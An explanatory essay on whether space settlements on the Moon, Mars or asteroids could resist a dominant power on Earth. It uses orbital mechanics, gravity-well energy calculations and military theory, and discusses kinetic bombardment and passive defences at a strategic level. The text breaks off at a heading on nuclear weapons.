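# Could Space Settlements Defend Themselves Against a Power on Earth?

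## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The defence of space settlements is a problem in military theory and space policy. The settlers are people who live permanently off Earth, whether on the Moon, on Mars, in the asteroid belt or in free-flying habitats. Their potential adversary is a terrestrial power, meaning a state, alliance or other actor that dominates Earth and the space around it. If some people left Earth to escape such a power, could it still compel or kill them?

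No space settlement exists and nobody has fought a war of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it is orbital mechanics, which is extremely well established. Some is engineering experience with spacecraft and sealed habitats, which is more limited. The rest is military theory developed for wars on Earth, and its conclusions may not apply in space.

### What an attacker might want

Whether a power on Earth could win depends on what counts as winning. It might want to destroy a settlement, capture it, coerce it or contain it, and these aims require quite different means.

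Destruction is the least demanding goal for an attacker. It has to do enough damage only once, and it need not land anyone or leave anything working. But the attacker gives up whatever made the place valuable, and if it fears revenge, it has to be thorough.

Capture is much harder because the attacker wants the mine, the shipyard or the people intact. Its troops or machines must arrive slowly enough to survive the landing, fight inside a pressurised structure without wrecking it, and then keep the air plant running with a staff who may not cooperate. Settlers who cannot win that fight can still damage what the attacker came to take.

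An attacker trying to coerce settlers wants them to do something, such as pay a tax, hand over a fugitive or shut a laboratory. A threat may be enough, but the settlers have to believe both that the attacker would carry it out and that it would stop once they complied. A power that could destroy a settlement in an afternoon might still fail to coerce it if the settlers don't believe it would kill them over a tax.

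Containment means keeping a settlement small, unarmed or cut off from trade. A power on Earth may manage this without firing a shot, but it has to watch the settlement for decades, with no natural point at which to stop.

Much loose talk about space war comes from confusing the capture of a settlement with its destruction. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* credits Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, with three strategies: annihilation (destroying the enemy's forces in one decisive battle), attrition (wearing those forces down) and exhaustion (eroding industry and public will). The article says a full assault in space would be difficult because of the distances and energy required, and predicts that the two sides would cut off supplies, bomb cargo ships and jam radio signals until one of them gave up. This reasoning is sound for capture,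 which requires an assault, but not for destruction. The same article points out that a large enough hole in a dome would kill thousands, and an attacker could make one without invading.

### Three stages of settlement

How long settlers could resist depends heavily on what they can make for themselves. Real settlements would fall along a continuum, but three stages are enough for the argument here.

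A *dependent outpost* needs cargo from Earth to survive. Strictly, it is a settlement only if its crew stays for good rather than rotating home. Its military position is the same either way, because a power on Earth can end it by not launching the next supply ship.

A *town* makes its own bulk goods, such as water, oxygen, propellant, building material and most of its food, which make up nearly everything it uses by weight. It still imports complex products such as processors, medicines, sensors and precision bearings, which weigh little but are essential. If these imports were interrupted, the town could survive on its stock until the first of them ran out.

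A *self-sufficient industrial society* also makes the complex parts and the machines that produce them, and raises and trains the people who run those machines. Only such a society could survive containment indefinitely. Self-sufficiency depends partly on biology. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* notes that colonising Mars depends on the untested assumption that humans can reproduce and thrive on another planet. If children could not grow up healthy in Martian gravity, which is a little over a third of Earth's, Mars would always need immigrants from Earth, however much industry it had, unless families could be raised in rotating habitats.

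Headcount is a poor guide to the stage. A mining camp of ten thousand people that imports its food is an outpost.

### Orbits, gravity wells and the rocket equation

A spacecraft in orbit is falling, but it moves sideways so fast that Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it drops. At the height of the International Space Station, this requires a speed of about 7.7 kilometres per second. The spacecraft needs no engine to stay up, but it cannot stop and hover over a chosen place.

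A gravity well is the region around a body that takes energy to climb out of and where objects gain energy as they fall in. Earth's is deep enough that, ignoring air resistance, an object thrown from the surface would need a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second to escape, and an object dropped from very far away would arrive at least that fast.

Engineers measure how hard a space journey is by its delta-v, the total change of speed the spacecraft must make along the way, which depends little on distance. Climbing from the ground to a low orbit a few hundred kilometres up takes roughly 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air drag. Going from that orbit to the Moon, nearly 400,000 kilometres away, takes only about 3.1 kilometres per second more if the spacecraft hits the surface without braking.

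What turns delta-v into money is the rocket equation:

mass ratio = e^(delta-v / exhaust speed)

The mass ratio is the mass of the rocket with its propellant divided by its mass without it, and e is about 2.718. The relation is exponential because the propellant that burns first has to push the propellant that burns later. A good chemical engine expels exhaust at around 3.5 kilometres per second, so reaching low orbit takes a mass ratio of e^(9.4/3.5), or nearly 15. About fourteen of every fifteen tonnes on the launch pad are therefore propellant, which leaves about one tonne for the tanks, engines and cargo.

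Capturing a settlement takes more propellant per kilogram delivered than destroying it. A craft that leaves low Earth orbit and hits the Moon needs a mass ratio of about 2.4. One that lands gently must shed some 2.7 kilometres per second on the way down, which raises the ratio to about 5.2, not counting propellant for the trip home. An attacker who wants the settlement intact must deliver all its soldiers, armour and air supply at the higher ratio. The penalty is smaller at Mars, where the thin atmosphere does most of the braking.

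Refuelling along the route reduces the effect of the exponential, because the calculation starts again with each fresh tank. *Musk Embraces the Moon*, a report from February 2026, noted that Starship, the giant reusable rocket made by the American company SpaceX, needs propellant transfer in space to go beyond Earth orbit at all, and that the demonstration of this had been repeatedly delayed. Refuelling also matters militarily, because a power on Earth can easily reach tankers in Earth orbit but would find it much harder to reach propellant that settlers make on the Moon or Mars.

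A launch window is the recurring period when the positions of two bodies allow a journey between them with relatively little delta-v (change in velocity). Earth circles the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth gains a full lap on Mars, and a window opens, about every 780 days, or 26 months. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of launching to the Moon roughly every 10 days, according to the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi. A ship can leave outside a window if it can supply the extra delta-v, and a power at war might choose to do so.

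### Offence, defence and deterrence

The offence-defence balance, an idea from strategy on Earth that recurs throughout the subject, is the question of whether a given sum buys more when spent on attack or on defence. If a settlement can pile up a metre of rock for less than an attacker must spend on a weapon to get through it, defence has the advantage, at least against that weapon.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by influencing the attacker's decision, and it comes in two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, so that it doesn't seem worth starting. A town deep in a lava tube with ten years of spare parts relies on denial, and could do so without owning any weapons.

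### From Heinlein to Deudney

The popular picture of a war between Earth and its settlers comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). A lunar penal colony, which ships grain to Earth with an electromagnetic catapult (now called a mass driver), declares independence. Earth lands troops, and the colonists beat them in the tunnels. The colonists punish Earth by using the catapult to throw rocks at it until its governments recognise the new state.

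Heinlein gives the colonists several advantages. They live underground and grow their own food, and the computer that runs the colony is on their side. They have also secretly built a second catapult, which keeps firing after Earth bombs the first. Strategists would call this a second-strike force, meaning weapons that survive the enemy's first attack and can still be used. Earth also wants the colonists' grain, which gives it a reason to spare them. Removing any one of these advantages would make the plot harder to sustain, and a dependent outpost would have none of them.

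Scholars came to the subject late. Most of the essays collected by the astrobiologist Cockell (2015) in *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth* grew out of a June 2013 meeting in London on freedom beyond Earth, held by the UK Centre for Astrobiology and the British Interplanetary Society. The contributors worry mainly about tyranny inside a settlement, where everyone depends on shared machinery for air. But Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter treat the lethality of interplanetary war as a basic limit on liberty in space, and Crawford, in a separate chapter, looks to a federation to keep the peace. Cockell also expects even a small band of settlers to have influence over Earth, because they would have "oversight and control over the geopolitically important places above the Earth's gravity well". This assumes that the settlers would hold those places, but a terrestrial power with its own rockets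 could get there too, and probably sooner.

The most sustained case against settling space at all is *Dark Skies* (2020) by Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. Deudney argues that expansion into space lowers humanity's chance of survival. One reason is that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also direct one toward it. He would prohibit colonies but keep satellites that serve nuclear security and the environment. He also warns that a nation with unchallenged military control of Earth orbit could dictate to all the others, which would amount to a world government.

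The retired engineer Kenneth Roy (2020), in a review also titled *Dark Skies*, finds that argument weak, since nuclear weapons can reach their targets without passing through space. Roy takes the danger of a world tyranny seriously, and suggests that colonies on Mars or in the asteroid belt might be the one outside force able to keep such a government in check, "at least somewhat". This is the hopeful answer to the question, but Roy doesn't say how the colonies would do it. Roy also recommends doing dangerous research at isolated facilities in space, because they "can be obliterated should something dangerous escape". Both ideas may be right for different places at different stages, but a colony that Earth can destroy whenever it chooses could do little to restrain a government there.

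### Where the plans stand

As of December 2026, nobody lives beyond low Earth orbit, and nobody has stood on the Moon since 1972. SpaceX has the most ambitious plans. In February Musk said it would turn from Mars to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years, and would start on a Martian city in about five to seven, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX to prioritise building self-growing city on moon* (2026). The company was aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027. By July Musk hoped SpaceX would carry up to tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within a decade, a figure he admitted was rather outrageous, according to Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September, on a flight that SpaceX cut short for safety, Scripps News reported. It must still demonstrate major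 capabilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars, Jones (2026) wrote in October in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*. NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April. It plans to rehearse docking in Earth orbit in the summer of 2027 and land a crew on the Moon in 2028, and the first launch for its base near the lunar south pole was due by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026). China intends to land two people by 2030, after uncrewed tests in 2027, 2028 and 2029, Smith (2026) reported in *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon*. Its chief lunar designer, Wang Xiang, wants a prolonged survey of the Moon before anyone starts using its resources, according to Global Times' *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026).

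The government programmes would produce dependent outposts at most. Musk's plans go further. TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图* reported in July that his lunar city is supposed to become self-sufficient. In August SpaceX told investors that it plans to build satellites in factories on the Moon, according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. Working factories would be a real step towards the town stage. Musk's dates are doubtful, though, because not long before the February announcement the plan was to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026. For now, anyone hoping to escape a power on Earth by Starship would have to leave from American soil with an American launch licence.

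## Gravity wells and who really holds the high ground

Writers on space war use the phrase "high ground" to reach opposite conclusions, though they all mean a position from which one side can see, reach and strike an opponent more easily than the opponent can strike back.

Some say the settlers hold the high ground because Earth lies at the bottom of the deepest gravity well of any rocky body in the solar system. Settlers outside the well could drop things on Earth, which would have to launch its own weapons against gravity. The lunar rebels in Heinlein's novel win their war this way, but the idea is older than the book. Flaherty's *The Jominian-Space Model* traces it to the 1950s, when military thinkers imagined a Moon base that could strike from out of sight while the United States and the Soviet Union fought on Earth. In 1981 the rocketry writer G. Harry Stine argued that projectiles gain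 speed going down the well and lose it going up, and that whoever is higher has more time to see an attack coming.

Others argue that the terrestrial power holds the high ground, because it controls Earth orbit and could extend that control into cislunar space. In *Seizing the Orbital High Ground*, Goswami argues that orbit provides the visibility, reach and security of high ground through surveillance, global communications and fast, precise force. Goswami is writing about rivalry between the United States, China and Russia and does not discuss settlers, but a state that won that contest would also control the orbits between the settlers and Earth.

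Both claims could be partly true, because the case for the settlers is about energy and the case for the power on Earth is about presence. The claim about energy is easier to check.

### How deep the wells are

Anything falling in from far away arrives at the body's escape speed or faster, so its kinetic energy per kilogram is at least half the square of that speed.

| Body | Escape speed (km/s) | Delta-v to leave from the surface (km/s) | Minimum impact energy (MJ/kg) |
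|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 | about 12.6 | 63 |
| Mars | 5.0 | about 5.5 | 12.6 |
| Moon | 2.4 | about 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt | 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.13 |

A rock reaching Earth from deep space carries about fifteen times the energy of its own weight in TNT, which releases 4.2 megajoules per kilogram. A rock reaching the Moon may carry only two-thirds the energy of its weight in TNT.

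Leaving a planet takes a little more delta-v than its escape speed because some is lost to gravity and air resistance. For Mars, ToughSF (2016), a hobbyist's blog, gives 4.1 kilometres per second for lifting cargo off the surface, which is enough to reach low orbit. Escaping Mars entirely takes about 1.4 kilometres per second more.

The xkcd webcomic *Gravity Wells* expresses the same depths as heights. Climbing out of Earth's well takes as much energy as lifting an object 6,379 kilometres against Earth's full surface gravity, and climbing out of the Moon's takes as much as lifting it 288 kilometres. The ratio of 22 to 1 matches the table and explains why the Apollo astronauts needed an enormous rocket to leave Earth but only a small one to come home.

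### One journey flown both ways

A deeper gravity well makes a weapon harder to launch out of it, and makes a weapon falling into it hit harder. NASA's *Round Trip Mars Mission Mass Challenges* describes gravity wells as multiplying the mass, and potentially the cost, of a human expedition. They do the same for a weapon, and the rocket equation gives the size of the multiplier.

A good methane engine has an exhaust speed of roughly 3.6 kilometres per second in a vacuum. Sending a projectile from Earth's surface to the Moon takes about 12.5 kilometres per second of delta-v, so a rocket with that exhaust speed needs a mass ratio of e^(12.5/3.6), or 32. Ignoring the weight of tanks and engines, each tonne on the launch pad delivers 31 kilograms to the Moon. Those 31 kilograms hit at about 2.5 kilometres per second, with 3.2 megajoules per kilogram, and release as much energy as 23 kilograms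 of TNT.

Sending a projectile from the Moon to Earth takes a velocity change of about 2.6 kilometres per second. That is enough to escape the Moon, make up for a small loss to gravity, and cancel most of the Moon's orbital speed so that the projectile falls towards Earth. With an exhaust speed of 3.6 kilometres per second, the mass ratio is e^(2.6/3.6), or 2.06. Of each tonne on a lunar launch pad, 486 kilograms reach the top of Earth's atmosphere, travelling at 11.1 kilometres per second with 61 megajoules of kinetic energy per kilogram. The total is equivalent to about seven tonnes of TNT.

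Seven tonnes against 23 kilograms gives the Moon an advantage of roughly 300 to 1 for each tonne launched. Saving propellant contributes a factor of about 16, and the longer fall multiplies that by 19. Real rockets would probably favour the Moon even more, because a rocket leaving Earth is nearly all propellant, and its tanks and engines take up much of the remaining mass. The Saturn V that carried the Apollo crews weighed about 3,000 tonnes at lift-off and sent fewer than 50 tonnes towards the Moon.

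The figure applies only to the Moon. A projectile from Mars has to climb a deeper well and then change its orbit around the Sun, which together take about 6.2 kilometres per second. The same calculation for Earth and Mars gives Mars an advantage of a little under 30 to 1. Ceres has almost no well, but anything leaving it for Earth must shed around five kilometres per second of its motion around the Sun. Its advantage is roughly 50 to 100 to 1, depending on how the route deals with the tilt of Ceres's orbit. The Moon is therefore the best of these places to launch projectiles from, but it is also the easiest for Earth to attack.

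### What 300 to 1 is worth

That ratio applies at the top of Earth's atmosphere, not at the ground. About ten tonnes of air lie above every square metre of ground, and a falling object has to push that air aside. A boulder two metres across weighs less than the air in its path, so it would lose nearly all its speed even if it stayed in one piece, and stone usually breaks up. In 2013, an object about 20 metres across and weighing some 12,000 tonnes burst roughly 30 kilometres up, near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave shattered windows and injured about 1,500 people but killed nobody.

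Bigger objects are more dangerous. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a report by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, puts the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia at 15 to 30 megatons. A smaller vehicle could get through the air if it were designed to survive re-entry, as missile warheads are, but the settlers would have to manufacture it rather than use mined rock. The Moon has almost no air, so whatever Earth sends arrives at full speed.

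If Earth launched 1,000 Starship-sized rockets a year, each weighing about 5,000 tonnes on the pad, the Moon could match the energy, at 300 to 1, by launching 17,000 tonnes a year, or 46 tonnes a day. A large mining town might manage that. But half of it would be propellant, and the remaining 8,000 tonnes, thrown as a single object, would be smaller and slower than the Chelyabinsk meteor. Thrown in smaller pieces, most of it would never hit the ground with any force. Earth's rockets would deliver the same energy to the Moon, nearly 120 kilotons of TNT over the year, ignoring tanks, engines and misses. All of it would reach the surface, and it would be far more than enough against one pressurised town.

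The slope also matters less if the weapon carries its own energy. A nuclear warhead explodes with the same force at the top of a well as at the bottom, so against a power on Earth with warheads, the Moon's advantage shrinks from a factor of 300 to the factor of 16 that comes from easier delivery.

How big would a settlement have to be before any of this counted? The following is a rough calculation, and it assumes that each side's launch industry is in proportion to its economy. Let k be the settlement's advantage per tonne launched, and f the size of its economy as a fraction of Earth's. The settlement can deliver as much energy as Earth when

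k × f = 1

With k at 300, f is 1/300, which means about 27 million people as productive as the average person on Earth. But a settlement that size is also a target 300 times smaller, and the same energy would do it far more harm. For the two sides to suffer equally in proportion to their size, the condition becomes

k × f = 1/f, or f = 1/√k

This gives 1/17 of Earth's economy, or nearly 500 million people. If the atmosphere removes nine-tenths of the energy arriving from the Moon, k falls to 30 and the requirement rises to about a fifth of Earth's economy. A lunar city of 50,000, in the range Musk talks about, would have one person for every 160,000 on Earth. Even with the full 300 to 1 advantage, it could deliver only about a five-hundredth of the energy that Earth could send back.

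These numbers could shift in the settlers' favour. The terrestrial power might control only part of Earth's industry, or have to keep most of its forces facing rivals at home. Settlers would also put far more of their effort into space travel than people on Earth do. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* puts the whole space economy at $383.5 billion in 2017, less than half a per cent of world output. Much of that money came from satellite television and other commercial services. If launching took up twenty times as large a share of a lunar economy as of Earth's, the 500 million would fall to a little over 100 million. But a terrestrial power that saw this coming could build more rockets, and it would have a great deal of spare industry for the job.

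### Where the metaphor breaks down

Unlike soldiers who dig in on a hill, a satellite in low orbit can't stay in place, and it drops below the horizon of any given town within minutes. A power that wants a satellite overhead all the time has to buy a fleet, most of which is over the wrong place at any moment. A satellite keeps pace with the ground beneath it only at about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and anything it sent down from there would take about five hours to arrive.

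Flaherty also cites an estimate that an attacking fleet would need to manoeuvre for days, and possibly weeks or months, before it could do anything useful. Radar and telescopes would track it throughout. Flaherty suggests that ships might hide among dead satellites and debris, but these would give poorer cover than a ridge gives troops on the ground. The distances between planets also keep changing. *Not so dark skies* points out that France and Germany always share a border, while the distance between Earth and Mars varies from 54.6 million to 401 million kilometres.

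Zweibelson (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Space Domain Beyond Historic Perspectives of Warfare*, blames the metaphor on armies' habit of applying old ideas to new places. Zweibelson draws on the American naval theorist J. C. Wylie, who distinguished sequential from cumulative war. In a sequential war, a commander uses each captured position to take the next and can plan the steps in advance. Seizing high ground is sequential in this sense. In a cumulative war, such as the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping, no single sinking is decisive, but the losses add up until one side can't go on. Zweibelson warns against assuming that any theory from land, sea or air will transfer to space, since nobody has yet fought a war there. Even the naval comparison is flawed, because a shattered satellite, unlike a sunken ship, may leave debris that obstructs both sides for years.

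This is a better argument against orbiting fleets than against settlements, because a town on the Moon has ground to dig into. But the town doesn't stay above any one place on Earth, since Earth turns beneath it, and a projectile on the path that takes the least energy needs about five days to come down.

Flaherty describes a war game between a fleet of armed satellites and a conventional force on Earth. If the conventional force loses its own satellites, it can use aircraft and balloons for reconnaissance instead. But the armed fleet is helpless without its control centres and antennas on the ground. Flaherty's solution is to move the fleet's command to the Moon or Mars. A settlement that ran its own ships would already have its command off Earth, though it would then have to protect itself.

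### Dolman's gate and Bowen's coastline

The American strategist Everett Dolman makes the fullest argument for the terrestrial power in *Astropolitik* (2002). According to McKenna's *In Search of Global Security* (2021), Dolman assumes that states compete with no authority above them. He argues that propellant is so expensive that ships will keep to the few routes that need the least of it, much as merchant ships keep to regular sea lanes. Whoever holds the narrow points on those routes can control the traffic without patrolling everywhere.

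Dolman considers low Earth orbit the most important of these points. He compares it with eastern Europe in the theory of the British geographer Halford Mackinder, who thought whoever ruled that region would command the Eurasian interior and eventually the world. Dolman therefore wanted the United States to withdraw from the treaties that restrict it in space, put lasers and kinetic weapons in orbit before anyone else did, and act as gatekeeper, letting others through to trade. He expected American rule to be benign because of the checks and balances in the US Constitution.

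A decade later Dolman (2012) defended the revival of classical geopolitics and predicted a war with China for control of outer space. Burris (2013), a US Air Force major, replied that the plan to seize low orbit was a "disquieting nostrum". According to McKenna, Havercroft and Duvall argue in *Critical Astropolitics* that the plan is contradictory, because Dolman says that rival states can't sustain cooperation but promises that American dominance would bring mutual gains. They also object that most of humanity would have no vote in the government that ruled it from orbit. McKenna is more sympathetic and thinks such dominance might make the world safer, but fears that the race to achieve it could bring nuclear powers close to war.

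A simpler objection is that low Earth orbit is a gate only for people who start from Earth. Dolman's gatekeeper could turn back ships supplying an outpost that depends on Earth, but a self-sufficient society on Mars that traded with the asteroid belt would never need to go near Earth orbit.

Other proposed chokepoints lie further out. Phillips-Levine and Phillips-Levine warn that blockading Lagrange points could lead to the loss of colonies on other worlds. At these points, the gravity of two bodies lets a spacecraft hold its position relative to both with little propellant. They are useful sites, but unlike a strait, ships can go around them. Blocking one would threaten a colony's survival only if the colony had put something vital there.

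Bleddyn Bowen, a British scholar of space warfare, thinks the high-ground metaphor is misleading. He argues that "high ground" can mean any place that gives an advantage, and that an advantage has never guaranteed victory. In 1870 the French army held excellent positions, and the Prussians went around them. In his book *War in Space* (2020), Bowen compares Earth orbit to a coastline. A navy has to travel to a remote ocean to control it, but guns on the shore can reach ships near the coast. Similarly, Bowen writes in a passage quoted by Wavell Room (2020), "Earth orbit is within weapons range of Earth's surface". An enemy who can't reach a satellite can bombard the ground station that controls it. Even weak states can use jamming, computer attacks and sabotage.

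Bowen is writing about wars between states on Earth, but his argument has consequences for settlers. If they sent a fleet to dominate Earth orbit, it would be within range of weapons from all over the planet. This is a strong objection to Cockell's idea that settlers would control the places above Earth's gravity well. But the settlers also gain an advantage, because a power on Earth can't be sure of keeping its rivals on the ground out of orbit, and one of those rivals might want to help the settlers.

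E-International Relations' *Review* of *War in Space* notes that the coastline comparison applies to Earth orbit but not to interplanetary space, which is much more like open ocean. Dennis (2020), in *On the nature of spacepower*, expects most near-term activity to stay below 36,000 kilometres, less than a tenth of the way to the Moon. Goswami includes a warning that even the US Space Force would be caught by surprise if an adversary put weapons on the Moon, because it can't properly monitor cislunar space. A power on Earth can therefore claim a strong position in Earth orbit, but for now its control of cislunar space is mostly an ambition.

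### Would Mars overtake Earth early?

Deudney's *Dark Skies*, which argues against settling space, makes the boldest claim for the settlers. Founders Pledge quotes him as saying that a Martian colony would probably gain military superiority over Earth "long before its population reached even a sizeable fraction of Earth's". His reasons are that Earth lies in a much deeper gravity well, that Mars is nearer the main asteroid belt, and that Martians would be good at space technology because they would depend on it almost completely. By the same logic, Mars would be at a disadvantage against settlers who didn't live on a planet.

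Founders Pledge credits the claim to Deudney and names nobody before him, but the fears behind it are older. Moon-base strategists raised them in the 1950s, and in the early 1960s the American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole warned that people might steer asteroids at Earth. Deudney adds that the danger could come early, because a small population would be enough.

Deudney is concerned with the distant future. In his review of the book, Bowen says that Deudney fears what a small Martian base might become, not the base itself. Quillette's *Why We Should Go to Mars* (2023) calls Deudney's arguments far-fetched. *Not so dark skies* makes a more useful criticism, that the book never quantifies anything.

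The gravity well is the easiest of Deudney's reasons to quantify, and it is weaker than it sounds. It gives Mars an advantage of a little under 30 to 1, a tenth of the Moon's. By the earlier formula, Mars would need almost a fifth of Earth's economy, or about 1.5 billion people, before the two sides could do each other equal harm in proportion to their size. Being close to the asteroids helps Mars only if asteroids make good weapons. Founders Pledge doubts that they do, because pushing one off course is easier than aiming it.

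Deudney's best reason is Martian skill in space technology. If launching took up twenty times as large a share of the Martian economy as of Earth's, the population Mars would need would fall to about 4 per cent of Earth's. Deudney could then be right about the proportion, but only if Earth kept its own launch industry small while Mars grew into a rival.

The history of settler societies suggests a slower process. A review of *Dark Skies* on the Bayesian Investor blog points out that North America became stronger than Britain, and counts only about 11 years of war in four centuries of mostly cooperative relations. The United States had passed Britain in population by the mid-nineteenth century, but its navy did not become larger than Britain's until the Second World War. A Martian population 4 per cent the size of Earth's would be about 350 million people, roughly as many as live in the United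 States today.

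## Attacking a settlement with projectiles, nuclear weapons and lasers

Gravity determines how much energy each tonne launched can deliver, but a settlement's survival depends on what that energy does when it arrives. The closest evidence comes from American studies of weapons in orbit, from nuclear tests above the atmosphere, and from craters that stray rocket stages and meteoroids left on the Moon.

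### Rods from orbit

The kinetic weapon with the fullest public analysis is a tungsten rod, kept in orbit and brought down on a target at several kilometres per second. Preston, Johnson and colleagues (2002) studied it for the American research organisation RAND in *Space Weapons Earth Wars*, without arguing for or against building it. Their example is a metre long and weighs about 100 kilograms, and they expected it to go through about 1.5 metres of steel or almost 3 metres of stone. At 6 kilometres per second, roughly the impact speed they wanted, it would carry as much energy as 430 kilograms of TNT. The rod would do nearly all its damage straight ahead, so it would suit attacks on a missile silo or a ship but would do little to a runway or a deeply buried bunker.

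The rods are expensive because a rocket has to push them out of orbit. As President Eisenhower's science advisers wrote in 1958, in a passage the RAND team quotes, "An object released from a satellite doesn't fall." It stays in orbit beside the satellite. To bring a rod straight down from a low orbit, a rocket has to change the rod's speed by 7 or 8 kilometres per second, about what an intercontinental missile needs. A rod in a higher orbit needs a smaller push, but it costs more to put there and takes longer to arrive. The rods also have to enter the air steeply and survive intense heating.

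The attacker would also need many rods. Preston and colleagues calculated that hitting any target on Earth within about an hour would require more than 30 rods in orbit for each one in position. Accepting a delay of two or three hours cuts that to about five. A rod based in a circular orbit needs 55 to 140 tonnes at launch per tonne of weapon delivered, while a missile fired from the ground needs 16 to 60. Bombing in the 1991 Gulf War used about 40 tonnes of fuel per tonne of bombs, so the figure for rods is not absurd, but a ground-launched missile could do the same job with less mass at launch.

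Some of these drawbacks disappear if the target is a town on the Moon. There is no air to heat the rod, and the attacker is rarely in a hurry because the town can't move. But the rod also gains much less speed as it falls, because the Moon's gravity is weaker.

### Why a direct approach hits harder

A spacecraft in low lunar orbit moves at about 1.7 kilometres per second. At an altitude of 100 kilometres, it needs to slow by little more than 20 metres per second to come down, but it arrives almost horizontally, so a ridge or a bank of soil may stop it before it reaches the settlement. It hits with 1.4 megajoules per kilogram, a third of the energy in the same mass of TNT. To come down vertically, it would have to cancel all its orbital speed and fall the 100 kilometres in the Moon's weak gravity, hitting at about 0.55 kilometres per second with a ninth of the energy of the near-horizontal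 impact.

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the route matters a great deal:

| Target and route | Arrival speed (km/s) | Energy (MJ/kg; TNT is 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, from low orbit | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Moon, cheapest path from Earth | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Moon, fast path from Earth | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Mars, from low orbit | 3.5 | 6 |
| Mars, cheapest path from Earth | 5.7 | 16 |
| Ceres, cheapest path from Earth | about 5 | about 12 |

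An attacker who puts a projectile into lunar orbit before striking uses propellant to remove more than half of its energy. Leaving low Earth orbit about 0.8 kilometres per second faster than necessary doubles the projectile's speed on arrival at the Moon and quadruples its energy, but requires only about a quarter more starting mass. At Ceres, almost all the energy comes from the difference between Ceres's motion around the Sun and the projectile's, so a settlement on a small asteroid gets little protection from the asteroid's weak gravity. Mars has about a sixtieth as much air above each square metre as Earth, enough to stop small stones but not large, dense objects.

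Two impacts on the Moon illustrate how much a projectile's speed matters. On 5 August 2026 the discarded upper stage of a Falcon 9, SpaceX's smaller rocket, hit the Moon by accident. *Assessment of the 5 August 2026 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Lunar Impact* (Anjum, 2026) estimates that the stage had a mass of about 4 tonnes and hit at 2.43 kilometres per second, with the energy of 2.8 tonnes of TNT. It left a crater 18 metres wide and less than 3 metres deep. A meteoroid that hit at 25.6 kilometres per second in March 2013 left a crater of the same width, but *The Flux of Kilogram-Sized Meteoroids from Lunar Impact Monitoring* (2014) estimates its mass at only 16 kilograms, about 1/250 of the rocket stage's. That mass estimate depends on how much of the impact's energy turned into light, which is uncertain.

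The estimated mass of an impacting object also depends on its assumed speed. A lunar impact in September 2013 released about as much energy as 15.6 tonnes of TNT. According to *A large lunar impact blast on September 11th 2013* (2014), the object weighed 450 kilograms if it arrived at 17 kilometres per second, or 46 kilograms if it arrived at 53. Rockets can't easily reach such speeds, since each additional 3.6 kilometres per second multiplies the starting mass by about 2.7. An attacker would probably settle for 3 to 10 kilometres per second.

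### Digging in, spreading out and shooting back

The Falcon 9 crater understates how deeply a settlement would need to be buried, because an empty rocket stage is a thin-walled tube, which makes a poor projectile. A few metres of soil would have been thicker than that crater was deep. Anjum calculated that a compact body of the same mass would have left a crater 46 to 57 metres wide. If it had the usual proportions of a fresh lunar crater, it would have been about 10 metres deep, with cracked ground below it. To survive a direct hit from a solid four-tonne projectile, a settlement would need perhaps 20 metres of cover, which some lava tubes may already have.

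Beyond that, extra depth favours the settlers. In the scaling rule Anjum used, a crater's width grows with the energy raised to the power of 0.26. If depth grows in proportion, an attacker needs about 14 times the energy to dig twice as deep, while the settlers only have to pile up twice as much soil. A long rod avoids this problem because doubling its length doubles the depth it reaches. But the RAND team's figures are for a rod that arrives faster than sound travels through the target, which is about 4 kilometres per second in stone. A rod dropped from lunar orbit or sent from Earth on the lowest-energy path would be too slow to meet that condition.

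Poor accuracy limits a projectile as much as the depth of its target does. Astronomers had predicted where the uncontrolled Falcon 9 stage would fall to within about a kilometre, which is not precise enough to hit a particular building. A guided projectile could be much more accurate. Settlers can build several small habitats a few kilometres apart, each with its own air plant and power supply, so that one hit cannot kill everyone, but this requires duplicate machinery and more airlocks. Some equipment can't go underground, including antennas, landing pads and the radiators that carry away waste heat, so an attacker may do serious harm without hitting any inhabited room.

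Settlers could also defend themselves with interceptors. On Earth, a missile defence based in orbit would need even more interceptors than the number of rods needed for an orbital attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Introduction to Space Weapons* cites an American Physical Society study that found worldwide cover would take many hundreds or thousands of interceptors. Settlers guarding one town could keep theirs on the ground beside it.

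Defenders have to break up a projectile well before it arrives, because without air to slow them the pieces keep going. If a collision throws the pieces sideways at 10 metres per second an hour before arrival, they spread over a circle 72 kilometres across and most fall harmlessly. If the collision happens a minute before arrival, the circle is only 1.2 kilometres across, with the town in the middle. The attacker can also send more projectiles than the defenders can handle, and add decoys such as empty balloons, which in a vacuum fly the same path as solid blocks of metal.

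A free-flying habitat can't shelter underground, but it can move. Shifting a million-tonne habitat by a kilometre over three days requires changing its speed by about 4 millimetres per second, which takes roughly a tonne of rocket propellant. That would be enough to avoid an unguided projectile. But a one-tonne guided projectile could match the move with about a gram of propellant. The habitat could dodge it only by waiting until the projectile had too little time or thrust left to correct, and a million-tonne habitat is unlikely to move quickly enough to do that.

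### Nuclear weapons without air

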